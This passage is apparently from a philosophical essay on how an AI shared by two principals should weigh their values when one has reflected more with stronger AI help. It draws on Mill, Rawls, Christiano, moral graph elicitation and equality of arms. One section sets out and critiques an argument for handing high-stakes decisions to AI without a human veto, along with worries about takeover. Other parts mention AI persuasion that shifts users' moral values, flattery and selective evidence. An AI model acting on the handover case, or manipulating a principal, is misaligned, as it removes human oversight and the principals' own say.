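The analogy is weaker in other ways. An assembly with binding powers decides for everyone, but under a 60–40 split Ben would still direct 40 units himself. He would have fewer clinics after losing ten units, but he would not have to follow Ada's judgment about how to run the rest. Lafont's argument applies most directly where the AI must make one choice for both of them. If Ben wanted to build a clinic on a marsh where Ada wanted to protect the herons, for example, extra weight would let her judgment settle the question for him.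 Lafont is also defending self-government among citizens of a democracy, and two companies that share an AI may owe each other less.

Ben's consent could satisfy Estlund, but it would not meet Lafont's objection. Lafont argues that freely choosing to defer doesn't make the deference any less blind, and that citizens who hand all political decisions to a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they can take the power back. Ben might therefore reasonably sell some of his budget but refuse to sell his say over the marsh.

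There is some evidence that the public shares Lafont's worry. She cites an experiment by Saskia Goldberg at the University of Stuttgart, in which participants wanted citizens' forums to have only minimal and clearly defined authority. Their views also depended on whether they liked the outcome, so some may have been judging the decision more than the procedure.

Lafont wants citizens to keep trying to convince one another instead. In *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, a review of her book, Thomas Christiano objects that people in modern societies disagree in good faith about so much that they may agree on little beyond abstract principles. Lafont's position allows people to disagree with a law, as long as institutions let them contest it and demand either proper reasons for it or a change. A shared AI could offer something similar by letting Ben challenge a decision and get an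 answer.

### Equality that both sides can see

Christiano offers a more direct case for equal weights. His book *The Constitution of Equality* defends a principle of public equality, which requires a society to treat its members as equals in a way that each can see. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano (2011) explains that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally, but that people disagree about how to do this. They can still treat one another as equals if they settle common questions democratically, protect liberal rights such as freedom of conscience, and guarantee everyone an economic minimum.

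The argument for an equal say starts from the fact that people make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Constitution of Equality* summarises it, each person therefore has an interest in correcting for others' biases, in feeling at home in the world, and in being treated as a moral equal. An equal say serves these interests even for people who lose, because they can still see that the procedure counted everyone equally.

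If the shared AI gave Ada a weight of 0.6 because it rated her values more highly, Ben would know that his judgment now counted for less, but he could not check the rating. He could check that two weights were equal if the developer published them, but equal weights hidden in a training process would not meet Christiano's standard.

Christiano thinks an equal say is most clearly just among people with roughly equal stakes. If the AI ran all of Ben's hospitals but only a few of Ada's parks, the case for equal weights would be weaker. Ben might then deserve more than half the weight because he has more at stake, regardless of who has reflected.

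Other people may also have a stake. The review asks why people whose lives a decision deeply affects should lack a say just because their other interests are less closely tied to those of the group. Suppose Ben's clinics discharge waste into a river that supplies a village downstream, and he has never thought about it. Equal weights would give his values as much influence as Ada's, even though she has been careful and he has overlooked the village. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* makes a similar objection to universal suffrage, arguing that people have a right to competent decisions from anyone who holds political power over them.

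The best reply is to limit what either principal may ask for. Christiano holds that a democratic decision loses its authority if it clearly violates basic rights, even if it only bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. Similarly, the AI could refuse to pollute the village's water for anyone. Raising Ada's weight to 0.6 would protect the village less well, since Ben could still pollute the river with his remaining 40 units. Ada's reflection might also lead her to pursue a harmful project of her own.

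Such limits don't settle the dispute about animals. Ada sees the herons as third parties whom Ben's clinic would harm, but Ben doesn't think they count as third parties. Christiano keeps the limits narrow because controversial ones would no longer treat people as equals in a way everyone can see. A ban on harming wild animals would probably be too controversial to include.

Ada would then have to persuade Ben or offer him a trade, and the herons might lose their marsh before she succeeded. If she is right, this is a real drawback of the view. Defenders can reply that the same rule would protect people from someone who reflected for a month and concluded that they didn't matter.

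### Persuading Ben

Equal weights leave Ada free to persuade Ben, and Lafont thinks the stronger side in a dispute owes the weaker side reasons. Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if his objections are hopeless, she should answer them, so that he can come to accept the rule instead of merely obeying it. In Lafont's second case, the mother forbids a vegan diet and, in answering her son, may find that he has the better argument. Ada would run the same risk in explaining herself to Ben, and could learn from it.

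In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested one way of helping people understand the other side. An AI interviewer talked to people for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on workplace policies, such as a higher minimum wage. The researchers then built a visual map of opinions where users could hear clips of people describing their experiences. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Those who used the map rated the decisions as more legitimate, trusted the process more and understood others better. The map didn't consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them.

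Ada might use a similar tool to show Ben why her side cares about the marsh. But the participants' wages didn't depend on the result, whereas Ben could lose a clinic. People can also accept a defeat without changing their minds, so a tool that makes losing feel fairer could help Ada get Ben to accept a bad deal.

Ada's stronger AI system might also flatter Ben or show him only the evidence that suits her. He would still hold half the weight but use it to serve her aims. Equal weights don't prevent this, so defenders also need rules about how Ada may persuade him. Estlund's account of political debate offers a starting point. When one side distorts a discussion with money or power, he allows the other to push back in ways that would be out of place in an ideal discussion, as long as the response is proportionate. Ben could insist on hearing Ada's case in person, get a second AI system to check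 it, or refuse to decide for a month.

### What equal weights keep equal

So far, "equal" could refer to resources, utility weights or seats in a moral parliament. Even with fixed utility weights, Ada's reflection can raise her share under Nash's rule, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reflection earns her no larger claim. Giving each side 50 units prevents this but also rules out some useful trades.

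Equal seats fit Estlund's and Christiano's arguments best, because both are about who gets a say. But if the delegates reach the Nash bargaining solution, Ada's share will rise in the same way.

Changing the fallback can prevent this. Suppose the existing 50–50 split stays in force whenever Ada and Ben fail to agree. Each will reject any offer of less than half the budget, so the split stays the same however much either of them reflects.

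Ada and Ben can still trade. If the AI also gives each side five marsh plots and five roadside plots, Ada can swap her roadside plots for Ben's marsh plots. She ends up with ten plots for wildlife, and he gets ten that patients can reach easily. Her reflection has helped her, but only through a deal that helps him too.

This arrangement also lets either side block a change that the other badly needs. If an epidemic filled Ben's clinics, Ada could refuse to release any of her 50 units. An exception based on Christiano's economic minimum could guarantee each side enough to meet basic needs without the other's consent.

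Equal seats don't settle who gets an indivisible thing that Ada and Ben both want, since a vote between them would be tied. They could toss a coin, which would be fair in one sense. But Estlund points out that nobody would accept coin tosses in place of elections, because we expect people's views to lead to better decisions than chance would. Before tossing a coin, Ada and Ben could each say how many units they would accept for giving up the marsh. If Ben would accept eight and Ada would give ten, she could have the marsh for nine, and both would be better off than under the terms they proposed.

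## The view that reflected values should count for more

Under equal weights, Ben's values count as much as Ada's in decisions about the marsh, even though he has never asked himself whether a heron's suffering matters. People who think reflected values should count for more object that this treats an unexamined opinion like a considered one, and that the herons suffer as a result. Ada has weighed arguments that Ben has not yet heard, so on this view she should have more than half the weight until he has thought about the matter as carefully as she has.

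### Mill's extra votes

The best-known defence of this idea is the philosopher John Stuart Mill's *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), which proposed extra votes for educated citizens. Mill wanted almost everyone to have a vote, but he didn't think the votes should be equal. He argued that when two people with a shared interest in some business disagree about it, one has to give way, and it is more unjust if the wiser one does.

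He applied this only to joint concerns. When a matter affects one person alone, that person decides, even if someone else is much wiser. Ada could therefore claim extra weight in decisions about the marsh, but not in decisions about how Ben's doctors arrange their waiting rooms.

Mill also thought that anyone would rightly feel insulted to have no vote, but that only a fool would resent a larger say for people who understand the subject better. Ben would keep a substantial say with 40% of the weight. By Mill's standard, Ben must also be able to understand the grounds for the difference and see that they are just.

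Mill rejected wealth as a ground for extra votes because he thought riches owed much more to accident than to merit. He looked instead for signs of education: a university degree, a skilled occupation held for perhaps three years, or an examination that the poorest citizen could sit. He was willing, though, to keep the double votes that some property owners already had until there was a better test of education. A test of reflection could also favor the rich, since better AI costs money.

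The limits he placed on the argument make it hard for Ada to use. He thought it impossible to tell which of two individuals is wiser, and thought large groups could be compared only roughly. Ada and Ben each stand for a group, but a month with one AI system is little evidence of how wise everyone on her side is.

Mill also insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else. If the AI settled disputes between two principals by a weighted vote, even a 51–49 split in Ada's favour would break this rule, because she would win every dispute. With five principals, one could have double weight and still hold only a third of the total. When there are only two, Nash's rule would fit Mill's condition better than a vote, because a 60–40 weighting would shift the budget towards Ada without letting her decide everything.

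He wanted the limit because people who hold all the power no longer need to give reasons. He thought the educated should be strong enough "to make reason prevail" but not "to prevail against reason". Ada, too, would have little reason to keep explaining herself to Ben once she could overrule him.

Ada's extra weight is supposed to last only until Ben catches up. Many interpreters have also taken Mill's scheme to be temporary, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant it to last indefinitely. Ada's extra weight might last too, because reflection has no natural end, and she could stay a month ahead of Ben if she keeps thinking while he catches up.

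### Judges who have tried both

Ada can offer a more specific qualification than education, because she has held two views and Ben has held only one. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill used a test of this kind to compare pleasures. He held that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer (quoted in Pomona College's course notes *Ethical Theory Spring 2019*). The judges must also be equally capable of appreciating both (quoted in MIT Open Learning Library's *Reading for Lecture 2*). If they disagree, the majority decides (quoted in *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*).

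The test doesn't help Ada against Ben, because his view is not the one she gave up. At most, she is qualified to rank parks for walkers against parks for wild animals. That supports her decision to redirect her own half of the budget, which equal weights already let her do. To judge competently between wetlands and clinics, she would need to have been as committed to clinics as Ben is.

Even if she had been, and had spent years running one, Mill's test would be a poor fit, because it covers only what people prefer "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation", and Ada changed her mind about her obligations. Extending the test to moral views also gives odd results. Someone who leaves a church and someone who joins it have both held both views, and each prefers the later one. If the majority of such judges decides, the truth about religion depends on whether more of them joined or left.

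Addiction causes a different problem. A compulsive gambler knows what life was like before gambling, but he can no longer compare it fairly with his life now. Some harmless changes also bias the comparison. People who train their palates on good coffee may stop enjoying instant coffee, and nearly all of them will say they prefer the good kind. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are better off, because the training took away their enjoyment of instant coffee.

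Mill thought that some people who have known the higher pleasures settle for lower ones because they have lost the capacity for the higher. The philosopher Steven Hales objects that people often choose the lower pleasure even when the higher one is available, as when a drinker takes a can of Budweiser over a fine strong ale. Mill could reply that such drinkers aren't competent judges. But if a judge can be disqualified for preferring the wrong thing, we can no longer use the test to learn which thing is better. Ben could disqualify Ada in the same way, by saying that her month of thinking about herons has dulled her sympathy for patients.

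Ada's best answer would be to state the case for clinics so well that Ben accepts it as his own. It would also help if some people who reflected as she did had moved from wetlands to clinics. Neither would prove her right, but each would make it less likely that she has lost sight of what Ben cares about.

### From one person's parliament to two

Ada seems able to make a more rigorous argument using the moral parliament. If Kira finds a good argument that animals matter, she would be irrational to keep the old allocation of seats out of fairness to the theory she now doubts. Ada may say that she and Ben should likewise reallocate the seats in their shared parliament in response to good arguments.

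An invented example shows how the numbers could work. An adviser thinks that herons are as likely to matter as not. From experience, she believes that people's first opinions on such questions are right 55% of the time and their reflected opinions 65% of the time, and that one person's mistakes don't make another's more likely. Ada says that herons matter and Ben says that they don't, so exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is Ada is:

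(0.65 × 0.45) / (0.65 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.55) ≈ 0.60

On these figures, the adviser would give Ada's view 60 of the 100 seats. If the adviser thought that Ada's AI system had steered Ada, leaving her reflected opinion no more reliable than a coin toss, the same calculation would give Ada's view 45 seats. Reflection justifies extra seats only if it makes people more reliable, and the calculation does not show whether AI-assisted reflection does.

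Even if it does, Newberry and Ord designed their parliament to handle one person's doubts, whereas Ben holds his 50 seats as a person with the same standing as Ada. Moving ten of his seats to her requires the further premise that seats should be allocated by each person's probability of being right, as estimated by someone other than Ben, even if he rejects the estimate.

Ben can object that his delegates represent both opinions and people who need treatment, and that those people need it just as much if he is wrong about herons.

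The premise is also least useful in the cases where it is most plausible. If Ben accepts the adviser's figures, he should become about 60% confident that herons matter and tell his own 50 delegates to take them into account, so no seats need to move. If he rejects the figures, moving his seats forces another person's credence on him, which again raises Estlund's question of what makes the expert the boss. The transfer makes a difference without overriding Ben's judgment only if he accepts that herons probably matter and ignores them anyway. But then the complaint is that he won't act on what he believes, which a month of reflection might not fix.

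### Ranking values instead of people

Another way to favour reflected values is to rank the values themselves without changing people's weights. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose a method for this called moral graph elicitation. They object to averaging people's values, or picking the most popular, because people learn what matters over their lives, and averaging loses the insights of the people who have learned the most.

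The method begins with an interview in which a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 asks each participant how an AI should answer a hard question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice they have made themselves and what they paid attention to when making it.

The system writes a values card from the answers, with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The list leaves out anything that is only of practical use. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but the card would include only her wish for a place that allows intimacy. The system merges cards that express the same value.

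GPT-4 then writes stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. The new value counts as wiser if it clarifies what really mattered in the old one, or balances the old one against other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. When a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new, and the values and arrows together form the moral graph.

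PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages, then scores the values. An arrow from a high-scoring value counts for more than an arrow from a low-scoring one.

For example, three values from the trial concern a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework. When motivation is the issue, participants judged it wiser to ignite curiosity than to instil discipline, because both aim at a sense of achievement, which curiosity produces more effectively. They saw no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment, so moving from one to the other would change the focus without being wiser.

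A value's score is the share of time that someone wandering around the graph would spend at that value. In the usual version of PageRank, she follows an arrow 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a value at random. She also jumps at random whenever no arrow leads onwards. The last column adds an invented judgment that a healthy family environment is wiser than curiosity.

| Value | With the arrow from discipline to curiosity | With an added arrow from curiosity to family |
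|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 26% | 18% |
| Igniting curiosity | 48% | 34% |
| Healthy family environment | 26% | 47% |

In the last column, curiosity and family each have one arrow pointing to them. Family scores higher because its arrow comes from a value that already has support, although nobody compared family with discipline directly. In the first column, family scores no higher than discipline, even though participants found discipline less wise than curiosity and found nothing wiser than family. This is a weakness of the scoring, since a low score may mean only that a value has few connections.

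The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* first reported the trial, which OpenAI funded, in October 2023. The 500 participants matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows in sessions that typically took 15 minutes. Afterwards, each participant saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position.

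One result resembles Mill's test. Among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers added more people's judgments, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in direct votes. People with relevant experience seem to have gained influence without anyone choosing them as experts in advance. However, this was one value on one question, and it came up in only 22% of 60 conversations.

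Everyone in the trial had the same AI interviewer, so the trial didn't test what happens when one side has better help. GPT-4 also wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. If Ada's system wrote the stories, it could make a move from clinics to wetlands look like a gain in wisdom. Ben could ask for a second set, just as well written, in which people move from wetlands to clinics.

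The method appeals to Ada because a good argument can win even if a majority doesn't already hold her view. Participants from both sides might agree that protecting parks for everything that lives in them is wiser than protecting them for walkers alone. The AI would then apply that value in both principals' parks, but Ada would gain no extra say over anything else.

Her dispute with Ben is harder to fit into the method. Someone who goes from valuing clinics to valuing herons hasn't discovered what she really cared about in clinics, so the method would define the change as a shift of focus. The graph would have no arrow between the two values and give no guidance on the marsh. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the method does not suit conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and suggest voting or separate AI models for them. Dividing 100 units between two projects is largely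 a conflict of that kind.

Later work has not yet tested the method between unequal parties. As the next step, Klingefjord's *Wise AI* raised $5,550 to fine-tune an open model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places the approach in a wider family of methods that represent the reasons behind people's values, and calls that family "still mostly theoretical".

### Handing the decision to a better judge

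If better reflection earns more weight, an AI's judgment may deserve more weight than Ada's or Ben's. Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He expects that they could become more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could decide faster when events move quickly. He wants them to keep revising their values in response to moral arguments, because every past society made grave moral errors and ours probably does too.

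His example of a likely error is the neglect of wild animals, the issue that divides Ada and Ben. He writes that almost all sentient beings are wild animals, yet most decisions ignore them. This is mostly because people have never thought about the question, and only rarely because they have concluded that wild animals don't matter.

Adelstein argues that it would not be enough for people to take advice from such systems and keep the final say. He thinks they would often ignore the advice, just as people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He compares a human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

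Before any handover, the proposal requires strong evidence that the systems aren't secretly pursuing other aims. The systems should also be skilled at philosophy, have stable preferences, remain willing to change their minds for good reasons, and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company. If the handover comes early, Adelstein would ideally give people a legal way to reverse it.

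He answers the charge that this would disenfranchise people by saying that we already delegate decisions to elected representatives. He also expects most future minds to be digital, and thinks that human rule might deny them far more than AI rule would deny us. As a compromise, humans could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use the rest of the universe. Ada and Ben could do this on a small scale by keeping their existing projects and letting the AI decide about land that neither has used yet. That wouldn't help with the marsh, which they both want now.

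Forethought's readers raised several objections. One reader argued that whoever controls the systems could make them virtuous, wait for the handover and then rewrite them. Adelstein had answered that systems under a corporation's sway wouldn't count as virtuous, but that doesn't address a later takeover. His essay suggests requiring AI systems from several companies to agree before anyone acts on their plans, which would make a takeover harder. The reader thought a conspiracy could still manipulate all the systems.

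Another reader asked how a system aligned with human values could adopt a different morality if it discovered that those values were mistaken. Others doubted that there are moral truths to discover. If there are none, Adelstein falls back on a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection, which depends on estimating those views.

His argument depends heavily on the stakes, since he thinks the lives of billions of beings could outweigh one person's loss of a vote. Newberry and Ord designed their parliament to resist this kind of argument. A theory's seats depend only on how likely it is to be true, so it can't gain influence merely by implying that more is at stake.

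The essay's argument also counts against Ada. If she deserves some of Ben's weight because she has reflected more, a system that reflects better than she does deserves some of hers. She could reply that she is entitled to a share because she has to live with the results, but Ben already defends his half for the same reason.

### Who certifies the reflection

All these proposals need someone to judge whether a person or system has reflected well. Ada's word isn't enough, because a conversation can feel like reflection even as it pushes her in a chosen direction. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) was instructed to ask people for their reasons, offer a few considerations that favoured one side and invite a small adjustment, without openly telling them to raise or lower their moral ratings. These people could sincerely report that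 they had thought things over.

So Ada needs a certifier, and Ben can ask who certified the certifier. If the answer is another person who has reflected well, he can ask who certified that person. This is an old philosophical problem called a regress, and it matters in practice here because each certificate could move part of Ben's budget.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, ignoring as far as possible whether they agree with the conclusions. The systems that do best would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, much as a keen reader can recognise a novelist who writes better than they do. Adelstein gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that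 find the right answers to important moral questions.

He acknowledges the ladder might fail. A perfect follower of Kant and a perfect utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree. The ability to recognise better work might also stop at some level, and errors could build up before anyone noticed. If each generation independently had a 90% chance of grading the next correctly, the chance of ten correct grades in a row would be about 35%. On Forethought's podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse also doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough.

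Adelstein prefers a plan that he credits to Carl Shulman, who also writes about advanced AI. Developers would train several highly capable systems with different rules for reasoning, such as how far to trust intuitions or prefer simple theories. They would see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or forecasting, and then rely on those rules for moral questions. Because the answers can be checked, developers could choose the rules without a judge, who would have to be assessed by another judge, and so on. By the same logic, Ada's good forecasts about shade trees would be some evidence for her view of herons. But a ruthless investor can also be an excellent forecaster, and Adelstein grants that moral questions may need the right starting intuitions, which success at forecasting might not supply.

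The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested an approach that accepts the circularity. As CodeSOTA's *What If Morality Had an Eigenvector?* explains, each person's moral weight depends on how highly others value them, and the opinions of people with more weight count for more. The aim is to find weights that stay the same when everyone's opinions are counted again. The method resembles PageRank and, unlike the moral graph, ranks people rather than values.

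The danger is that vouching can reward a group for its size rather than its wisdom. Suppose three of Ada's people each vouch for the other two, and two of Ben's vouch only for each other. If everyone starts with a score of 1, each round doubles the scores on Ada's side and leaves Ben's unchanged. After ten rounds, hers are at 1,024 and his are still at 1, so her side has practically all the weight just because it has one more member.

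Ada and Ben could instead agree on a public standard, such as having full information and being free from manipulation. Edelman and colleagues point out that such standards depend on further value judgments, because someone must decide what counts as full information. Ada would include films of herons dying in a drained marsh, and Ben would include an afternoon in a crowded waiting room. A certifier that required only the films would favor Ada before anyone began to reflect.

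## The view that reflective resources must be equal first

Ben may object to the renegotiation before he has heard what Ada wants. She has spent a month thinking with a strong AI system, while he has only received a letter asking for new terms. On the view that reflective resources must be equal first, this difference alone makes the talks unfair, even if Ada asks for no extra weight and her new values are better than her old ones. On this view, the existing agreement should stay in force until Ben has had a comparable chance to think.

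Holding half the seats doesn't give him that chance. If he sends his 50 delegates to bargain before he has examined his priorities, they may trade away something he would have refused to give up after an afternoon of answering good questions. Ada already knows which of her demands she still stands by after a month of criticism.

### What a right is worth

John Rawls distinguished a liberty from its worth. A rich woman and a poor man may both have the right to stand for office, but the right is worth more to her because she can pay for a campaign. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, as long as the economic inequality behind them left the poorest people with as much as possible. He made an exception for the political liberties, which he said must keep their "fair value". As quoted in Fabienne Peter's *The Political Egalitarian's Dilemma*, he held that citizens who are "similarly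 gifted and motivated" should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy and holding office, whatever their class.

Rawls made the exception partly because there is limited room for political influence. People with more money can combine to crowd out people with less, whereas one person's worship rarely gets in the way of another's. Ada's month of reflection is like worship in that it didn't stop Ben from thinking, but the renegotiation is like politics because there are only 100 units and one marsh. Rawls's reasoning would therefore let Ada reflect as much as she likes and require parity only when she wants to use the results to change the agreement.

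Rawls also refused to guarantee everyone an equal worth of every liberty. Under such a guarantee, people whose religion requires pilgrimages could claim extra resources to pay for them, and he expected this to divide society. Similarly, if Ada says she can't think properly about herons without spending a month in a wetland, Ben shouldn't have to fund the trip. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, which people can't easily leave, so his argument is strongest if Ben would find it hard to do without the shared AI.

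The political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson proposed a more demanding ideal in 1997, which they called equal opportunity of political influence. As Peter quotes them, it means that no inequality unfairly advantages or disadvantages anyone, and that each citizen has the personal resources to take part effectively. They thought the most important of these resources were basic cognitive abilities and skills. They also counted the capacity to form authentic preferences among these resources, because people in bad circumstances often adapt to them by wanting less.

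Ben's side may have done this. Perhaps his villages ask for clinics only because nobody there ever expected a hospital. If the AI takes that request at face value, the villages will get too little even with equal weights and a brilliant negotiator. So they have a reason to reflect before they bargain, apart from catching up with Ada.

James Bohman, also writing in 1997, used the term "political poverty" for a group's inability to take part effectively in democratic decisions. Such a group can't get its concerns discussed but must still live with the decisions, and others may treat its silence as consent. Ben would be in this position if Ada sent him a 200-page proposal and the shared AI counted a month without a reply as agreement.

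Bohman's remedy has a floor and a ceiling, as Martikainen explains in *Political Poverty as the Loss of Experiential Freedom*. The floor requires that every citizen be able to start a public discussion and take part in it effectively. A group with enough money can still fall below it, for instance if nobody takes its members seriously. Under the ceiling, powerful groups may not keep a subject off the agenda by threatening to stop cooperating. If Ada threatened to leave the shared AI whenever Ben mentioned hospitals, no amount of help with reflection would make the talks fair.

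### Three standards of parity

These writers agree that Ben needs resources of some kind, but "equal" could mean equal inputs, a minimum that both sides must reach, or an equal ability to use the help.

Suppose both sides get the same model and 20 hours with it. Ada's people have used AI for years and work through five serious objections to their own views in an hour. Ben's people are new to it, the model works poorly in their language, and they get through two an hour. After 20 hours, Ada's side has worked through 100 objections and Ben's 40. Ten more hours each would bring the totals to 150 and 60, so the gap would grow from 60 to 90.

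| Standard | Help for Ben's side | Objections Ada's side works through | Objections Ben's side works through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inputs | The same model for 20 hours | 100 | 40 |
| A minimum of 60 objections | The same model for 30 hours | 100 | 60 |
| Equal ability to use the help | The same model for 50 hours, or 20 hours with enough training and language support to work at Ada's pace | 100 | 100 |

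Counting objections is a crude measure, and the numbers are invented, but there is evidence for the pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* describes usage data from February 2026 in which people who had used Claude for longer got better results. Some of this may be because people who get poor results stop using it. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* concludes that developing countries need to build skills and adapt AI tools to local languages and institutions, not just import the tools.

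Equal inputs are easy to check, because Ada and Ben can confirm that they used the same model for the same number of hours even if they disagree about what good reflection is. But equal inputs still leave Ben at a disadvantage in the example, and his disadvantage grows as the developer supplies more of the help that he finds harder to use.

A minimum lets Ada stay ahead as long as Ben knows what he wants and can defend it. *Agentic Inequality* discusses a similar idea called universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to a useful AI agent, even if some people had better ones. A minimum works well for things like food, where one person eating more doesn't make anyone else hungrier. But in a negotiation, the value of Ben's preparation depends on Ada's. Sixty objections may be enough against her 100 but far too few against 1,000.

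A low minimum could even harm Ben. Martikainen warns that when people are formally included in a decision but have no influence, others can use their inclusion to hide this. Ada could say that Ben has no grounds for complaint because he had a free chatbot subscription.

Equal ability fits the argument for parity best, but it faces what Peter calls the political egalitarian's dilemma. If a democracy equalises only general means such as rights and income, some people still can't take part as equals. If it equalises abilities, it must first decide which abilities matter and how people acquire them, and citizens disagree about that. If a country requires a certain education for taking part in public debate, a minority that thinks this education is biased will find it harder to object, because the matter was settled before the debate began.

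Anyone who prepares Ben for the talks must decide whether to cover animal suffering. Covering it favours Ada's case, and leaving it out favours Ben's existing view. Peter sees reasons to prefer the standard based on means, and thinks people should in any case be able to debate the conditions themselves.

Ada and Ben could avoid part of the dilemma by giving Ben's side a reflection budget and letting him choose how to spend it. His side might buy translation, time off work, a second AI system or a week with a philosopher. The size of the budget would depend on how far behind they started, which the two sides could still dispute, but nobody would have to approve what they study.

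### What there is to equalise

*Agentic Inequality* sorts differences in people's access to AI agents into availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether a company sells an agent in Ben's country, whether the law allows it and whether he has the infrastructure to run it. It also covers whether he can afford the agent, understand its language and navigate it. Legal and technical access is of little use to him if he can't do these things.

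An agent's quality includes its knowledge and reasoning, speed, reliability, access to other tools, and disposition. According to the paper, reasoning and tools will probably matter most for inequality. For Ben's reflection, disposition could matter just as much, since an agent that agrees with everything he says won't find the weak points in his views. He may also need different agents for different tasks. In the paper's example, an aggressive disposition can help in a negotiation but cause trouble in customer service. An agent that negotiates well might likewise be bad at helping Ben work out what he cares about.

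Quantity matters because many agents can work on a problem at once. Ada could have 100 of them examine the agreement from different angles overnight. Ben can partly make up for a weaker model by running several, especially if they differ from one another. Nearly identical agents tend to repeat each other's work, so buying him 100 copies of the same cheap one could waste money.

The framework also highlights dependence, since people with few other resources rely more on their agents and suffer more when these fail. If both sides' systems went down during the talks, Ada could call her lawyers, but Ben might have nobody to call. The three dimensions don't cover time or freedom from pressure. A nurse who works nights may have an excellent model and still be too tired to ask it anything difficult.

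Figures on access mostly count users. Microsoft (2026) estimates that 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North used a generative AI product in the first half of 2025, compared with 13.1% in the Global South. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *微软报告* (2026) that Microsoft's figures had risen to 28.8% and 16.2% by the second quarter of 2026, with the United States at 33.0%. These estimates start from usage data that Microsoft collects, and they count someone who used a chatbot once to write a birthday message the same as someone who spent a month using one to question her values.

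Differences in the amount of use appear larger. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* reports that Claude use per working-age person is about four times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. This figure covers only Claude, and people in poorer countries may favour other products.

People also use AI for different things. Anthropic (2026) found that people use Claude mostly for work, but that coursework use is highest in the countries with the lowest incomes and personal use is highest in rich ones. Thinking about one's values is closer to personal use than to coursework, so Ben's people might have little experience of using AI this way even if they use it often. Anthropic also concluded that income per person explains much of the difference in use between countries. A country with 1% more income per person has about 0.7% more Claude use per person, so doubling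 income implies about 62% more use. But Strauss (2026) reanalysed the data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. National income is therefore a poor guide to how much help Ben needs.

Within a country, users get different versions of AI depending on what they pay. In December 2024 OpenAI began selling a $200-a-month version of ChatGPT while also offering a free one. *Agentic Inequality* predicts that premium products will provide stronger reasoning or faster answers, though a cheaper product may be good enough for many tasks. Ben may misjudge whether his product is good enough, as the people with weaker agents in Project Deal did.

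Money can't remove some differences. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that capable at mathematics for several months. If Ada worked at such a company, she could reflect with a system that Ben couldn't buy. If the principals are states, Ada's government might sell Ben's an export version with weaker planning abilities, a possibility that *Agentic Inequality* raises. Either gap would call for an agreement on access, because a subsidy would only let Ben buy more of what is already on sale.

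AI could also narrow the gap between Ada and Ben. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help the wealthy now get from lawyers, consultants and personal assistants. Ada could probably have hired such people before either side had AI. So a decent AI system might leave Ben closer to her than he was before, even if hers is better.

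### Courts, marriages and climate talks

Lawyers and diplomats have long dealt with parties who are unequally prepared. The European Court of Human Rights treats "equality of arms" as part of the right to a fair trial. Under this principle, each side must have a reasonable opportunity to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent.

In the best-known failure, McDonald's sued two campaigners, Helen Steel and David Morris, for libel over a leaflet. They had little money, and English law gave them no legal aid. With some help from volunteer lawyers, they mostly defended themselves against an experienced legal team in a trial that lasted 313 court days. They lost much of the case and were ordered to pay damages. In *Steel and Morris v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair. It also said that a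 state need not use public money to make the two sides completely equal.

The main weakness of a fixed minimum is that it ignores how the help someone needs depends on the opponent. The court's test avoids this. Two campaigners with a volunteer lawyer might have had a fair trial against a neighbour. By the same test, the help Ben is due would grow with the strength of Ada's system, but it would not have to match that system fully. The ruling came years after the libel trial, which is a reason to check Ben's resources before the talks rather than compensate him afterwards.

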